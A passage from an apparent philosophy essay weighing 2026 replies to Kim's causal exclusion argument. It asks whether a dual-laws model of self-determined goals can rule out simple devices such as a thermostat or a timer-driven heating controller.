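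*Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (2026) replies that Kim confused the closure of the physical world with closure within one level. The paper's model does show that one level can depend on another while the physical world remains closed, but Kim's argument needs only the physical world to be closed. The paper adds that Kim didn't consider higher levels made of many elements. But the number of elements makes no difference, because we can substitute for a thousand of them in the same way as for one.

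Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, accept that physical states alone determine every change in the system as physics describes it. The higher level is independent only in a causal description, which describes what we could change by intervening. Warming a room raises the reading on a thermometer, for example, but forcing the reading up doesn't warm the room. In this sense, c is a cause, because changing the relation stored in the chip would move the arms, even if no one touched them. This defence of higher-level causes is reasonable, but it also applies to very simple devices, since turning a thermostat's dial is the same kind of intervention.

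The dual-laws model may not exclude such devices either. Suppose a heating controller keeps a bedroom as warm as the living room by day and as warm as the hallway at night. A timer changes the required relation, and valves reduce the error. The controller seems to fit both equations, with the timer in the role of the "I". Ohmura and colleagues distinguish switching goals from generating them, and they intend their model for systems that determine their own actions. But they acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system could determine meaningful goals from within, and without an account of that, we can't use the equations to explain why a timer isn't enough.
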